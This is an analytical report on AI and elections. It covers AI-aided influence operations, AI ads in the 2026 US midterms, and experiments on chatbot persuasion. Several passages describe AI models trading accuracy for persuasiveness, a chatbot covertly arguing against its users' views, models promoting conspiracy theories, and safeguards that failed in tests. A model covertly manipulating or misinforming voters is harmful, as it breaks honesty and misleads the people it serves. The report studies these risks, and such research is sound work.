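Influence operations are organized and usually covert efforts, often by a state, to shape opinion in a target population. In 2024, companies that look for these operations reported that they used AI widely but reached few people. In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, and had seen no evidence that AI had helped them make a breakthrough in building viral audiences. In December, Meta said it had taken down around 20 covert operations, and that AI had given them only incremental gains. Meta also said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated.

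Microsoft's analysts attributed one of that year's more successful fakes, a video accusing Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, to a Russian group. The video used an actor, as the skeptics would predict. But all three companies sell or give away generative AI, so they have an interest in reporting that it does little damage. They can also report only on the operations they catch, and clumsy operations are easier to catch than good ones.

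In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real outlets. This is harder to fit into the argument, because those outlets already have an audience and some of its trust, while a network of fake accounts has to build an audience from nothing. An operative who gets a story accepted by a real outlet therefore avoids the bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

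Planting false stories in newspapers is an old tactic. In 1983, the KGB planted a story in an Indian newspaper claiming that the United States had created AIDS, and the story eventually spread around the world. To place a story, someone has to write clean copy in the right language, invent a plausible author, and answer an editor's emails. A language model can help with all of these tasks, so it can make propaganda easier to distribute as well as to produce. Small newsrooms with few staff to check submissions would be the easiest targets.

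This weakens the distribution argument without refuting it. The figure of almost 100 placements measures output, like the number of posts from a fake account, and not how many people read or believed the stories. If most appeared on obscure sites, the operatives got past the editors but still failed to find an audience. Evidence that large outlets repeated the stories, or that the stories changed how a community talked about an issue, would weaken the skeptics' case much more.

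### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The 2024 finding partly reflects timing, since campaigns are slow to adopt new tools. In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in the previous cycle, according to a report from the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

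The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, followed the rise through the year. It published its counts in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reports the group's October figures in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

| Count published or ending | AI ads identified | Spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
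|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% | 81% |

The project's staff find these ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and spotting AI visuals themselves. They warn that they miss some. Because they search for disclaimers, the ads they miss are probably less likely to have one, so the true share of undisclosed ads may be higher than the table shows.

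The increase in spending on AI ads since 2024 looks dramatic because the project found less than $50,000 of it that year. An ad counts even if AI only generated a shot of a handshake that would otherwise have come from stock footage. AI ads were also a small part of total ad spending. Advertisers spent nearly $500 million on US Senate races alone in the three weeks after Labor Day, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

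AI content has also spread beyond paid advertising. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates who ran for US offices, from mayor to Congress, between 2023 and 2025. It found that detectable AI content rose significantly over the period and that campaigns rarely disclosed it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents. Candidates in federal races used modestly less in states with laws on deceptive election AI, but there was no such reduction in state or municipal races. Those laws mostly cover only "materially deceptive" content, and much of the detected content may be ordinary campaign copy.

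Much of the 2026 advertising was also too absurd to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes AI videos from California that showed Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman and gubernatorial candidate Steve Hilton as a gladiator. The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, were closer to deception. In one from the campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, a lifelike Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking him. Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country.

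His win does not show that the ads failed to sway voters, because he might have won by more without them. The Texas race attracted over $112 million in advertising between 8 and 27 September alone, most of it from outside groups, and no one can isolate the effect of a few AI ads from a single result. Losses by candidates promoted by AI content are equally hard to interpret. Pratt lost his primary even though AI videos promoting him had "racked up millions of views" (Washington Monthly, 2026). But he was a Republican in a heavily Democratic city, and for a while he looked likely to reach the runoff, so the videos could have helped him get that close.

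FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads may backfire because Americans distrust AI. If so, the 2026 ads could even have hurt, on balance, the campaigns that ran them. But nobody seems to have measured their effect on votes. That would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads, for instance by withholding them from randomly chosen areas. For now, the midterms confirm the 2024 finding that a lot of AI content can circulate without visibly disrupting an election, though the finding that there was little such content no longer holds.

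### What the counts could be missing

Trackers record what journalists and fact-checkers notice, so they seldom include what people send each other on WhatsApp or in closed groups, and they cannot include a fake that nobody recognized as one. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the small number of cases in their database could mean that many are missing, though they note that other databases are of a similar size. A skeptic can reply that trackers also miss cheap fakes in private messages, so the ratio of AI fakes to cheap fakes should still hold.

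That reply works only if AI fakes and conventional fakes are equally easy to spot, and they probably aren't. A fact-checker can expose a doctored clip by finding the original footage, but a cloned voice on an invented phone call has no original to find. The better AI gets, the more the recorded ratios will understate its share. But a fake that reached millions of people would be hard to miss, since somebody would complain. Undetected fakes are a more plausible worry when there are many of them and each reaches few people.

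The number of fakes also doesn't measure their effect on votes, which both sides tend to forget when the numbers suit them. People who warned about AI before 2024 equated a large number of fakes with a swung election, and some readers of the 78-case analysis treat a small number as proof that no votes moved. One convincing forgery on the eve of a close vote could affect the result more than a thousand memes. The skeptics' best reply is that journalists across the world spent 2024 looking for such a case and did not report one. That is decent evidence against large and obvious effects, but poor evidence against a shift of half a percentage point, which nobody could have seen from election results alone.

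Kapoor and Narayanan say their demand argument may apply best to polarized countries with close races, where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. Almost everyone there has already picked a side and heard plenty from it. They add that, as far as they know, AI misinformation mattered less than feared in every country that voted in 2024, but outside polarized races that claim rests on observation alone. Romania's first round differed from these races because it had a crowded field and a candidate many voters had barely heard of. Primaries, in which party loyalty offers no guidance, and local races that get little news coverage also differ. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a mayoral candidate in Louisiana who gave a deepfake ad as one of the reasons for his defeat. Losing candidates are bad judges of why they lost, but such an effect is more likely to be found in a small-city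 election than in a presidential one.

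## Whether AI persuasion can change votes at scale

In experiments, conversations with chatbots have repeatedly changed people's political opinions, sometimes by a lot. Studies of actual elections, including counts of deepfakes and AI ads, have repeatedly found little effect. This is the main factual disagreement between the two sides, but the findings conflict less than they seem to. Experiments measure how a conversation affects someone who has it, while an election result also depends on how many people have one, which side it favors, and what else they hear before they vote.

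### How far a chatbot can move an opinion

Probably the largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat averaging nine minutes. The researchers compared people whose chatbot argued for a set position with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

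Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model for a particular behavior, could matter more to persuasion than the model's size. The team trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open models. It also made the smaller one, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4.

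The models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most effective techniques would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to invent its evidence did not make it more persuasive.

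Some of these results may not hold for every model or setting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructions to use information made OpenAI's GPT models less persuasive. A smaller experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation was little more persuasive than a single generic message, while the *Science* study found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive.

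In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI model changes people's opinions of candidates. They randomly assigned people to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election, and compared those who heard opposite cases. In the US experiment, a chat of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger than those usually found for video ads, and about a third remained more than a month later. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

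### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI in the same kind of conversation, which the comparison with ads did not test. The study compared several leading models with four kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. Participants again rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

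| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, even though they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. So its advantage probably comes from the volume of claims it can make, and a campaign using text messages or a phone line might lose much of it. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard had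 almost no relation to whether they thought the other side had made things up.

The AI also changed behavior. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants gave real money, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

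Most of the effect on opinion was gone within months. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. If votes follow the same pattern as these policy opinions, a conversation in January would keep about a seventh of its effect by a November election. Campaigns would do better to hold such conversations close to the election or to repeat them, though nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated open conversations accumulate.

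### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People usually open a chatbot to get help with something, and politics comes up only occasionally. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

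Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. These points are not comparable with those in the other experiments, which used a 0–100 scale that records every small movement. On a two-answer question, people count as moved only if they switch sides, though a small change of mind can be enough for those near the middle.

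Velez and colleagues found that a chatbot that argued against its users' views had only a small effect. This suggests that secretly using a popular assistant to campaign would have little effect, and it weakens the fear that private conversations will gradually change people's politics over months. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mainly fear that chatbots will agree with their users and harden their existing views, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also covered only one policy, and the small effect combines how often people raised the topic with how well the argument worked when they did. An assistant that kept bringing up politics might move people more, although they would be more likely to notice.

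### Why the effect may not reach the ballot

Paid participants talk to a chatbot for longer than most voters would choose to. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, a voter who dislikes this kind of outreach can close the window. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies of AI persuasion enforce exposure and ignore whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

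Voters in an election also hear from both sides, whereas participants in these experiments heard only one advocate. Opposing campaigns can buy access to the same models, and if they reach similar voters equally well, much of the effect cancels out. It does not cancel out if one side uses the technology far more, or if a developer decides which arguments its model will make. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in the second case, AI suppliers would gain power even if every campaign had equal access.

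An attitude scale is also a poor guide to votes. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump, while the same shift could decide the vote of someone at 49. A shift of 3.9 points therefore does not mean that 3.9% of people would switch their vote, and the true share could be much smaller.

### The cost of getting voters to talk

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Its two survey experiments, with 10,417 people, tested acceptance. Chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive. Each raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 after five weeks.

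To estimate the cost of exposure, the team bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. It spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message, or $3.68 per conversation including the cost of running the model. If 5% of conversations persuade someone lastingly, each persuaded voter costs about $74. Paying people $1 to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, lowered it to $48. The team estimated that ordinary video ads cost $100 per persuaded voter.

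The apparent savings depend on an assumption that strongly favors chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video ad would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose median guess was 14%. At 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If both methods lost the same share of their effect, ads would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper than chatbots. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a YouTube ad to finish, so an equal discount would be unfair to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. They also count a changed opinion on tuition fees as a vote.

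The figures on reach depend less on that assumption. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid version of the Meta ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the generous assumption, 57,000 votes. Conversations with all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would produce 5,500 votes on the same assumption.

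Newer models are better at persuading the people they talk to. In their 2026 experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that models from four companies raised support for in-state tuition by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. This overturns the earlier finding that the two were about equally persuasive. Better models do much less to solve the problem of reaching people, since many never see the argument if they don't reply to the first message.

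American campaigns tried AI text conversations with voters in the 2026 midterms (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 who responded and 170 to 340 who stayed engaged for at least an hour.

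### A hypothetical election

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, and that 2 in 100 of them switch from one leading candidate to the other, all in the same direction. Then 0.16% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the rival, so the margin between them moves by twice as much, or 0.32 percentage points.

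If 2% of voters who discuss an election with a chatbot switch their vote, and 50% of all voters have such a conversation, then 1% of all voters switch. If they all switch in the same direction, the margin moves by 2 points, which would decide many close elections. If equal numbers switch in each direction, the margin does not move, however many people talk to chatbots. Exposure and direction therefore matter as much as persuasiveness, but the experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure persuasiveness.

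Velez and colleagues tested a covert chatbot that moved about 1 person in 100 from one side of a two-option policy question to the other. If votes responded the same way, which is a large assumption, the shifts in the example would be half as big.

Tadepalli argues that if AI advertising worked, Republicans, who did most of it, should have beaten their polls in 2026. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. But polls can miss for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a shift of 0.32 points. Most of the AI ads were also videos, not conversations with chatbots. The comparison makes a large effect from AI ads less likely, but it can't rule out a small effect from chatbots. A shift of 0.32 points would rarely change who wins, though some elections are closer than that. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

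### What voters ask chatbots

Exposure to chatbots is already substantial if it includes everyone who asks one about an election. In the United States, 8% of adults reported using a chatbot for information on the 2026 election. But these people were looking for information, and the chatbot had no instructions to persuade them. The company that runs a chatbot could change its instructions, as could an intruder who gained control of it, but a campaign cannot change the instructions of someone else's chatbot. The 8% in the hypothetical election would match this real 8% only if every one of these users encountered persuasion in the same direction.

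A chatbot can also keep someone from voting, without persuading them of anything, by giving the wrong deadline or polling place. In audits, about 5% to 8% of answers about voting logistics were wrong. That is a poor record for questions that an election office can answer correctly. Random mistakes would not systematically favor one candidate, but mistakes would do more harm if they were concentrated in one state or one language.

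The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, has tested chatbots on election conspiracy claims and on recognizing AI-made media. Some safeguards failed in its tests of image generation. A chatbot's accuracy about election deadlines is weak evidence of how it will handle a conspiracy theory, because a believer may present a whole story with supposed evidence instead of asking a question that has one official answer.

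Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to argue for them. A company can easily add such an instruction to its own chatbot, but someone who runs an open model to spread a conspiracy theory has no reason to.
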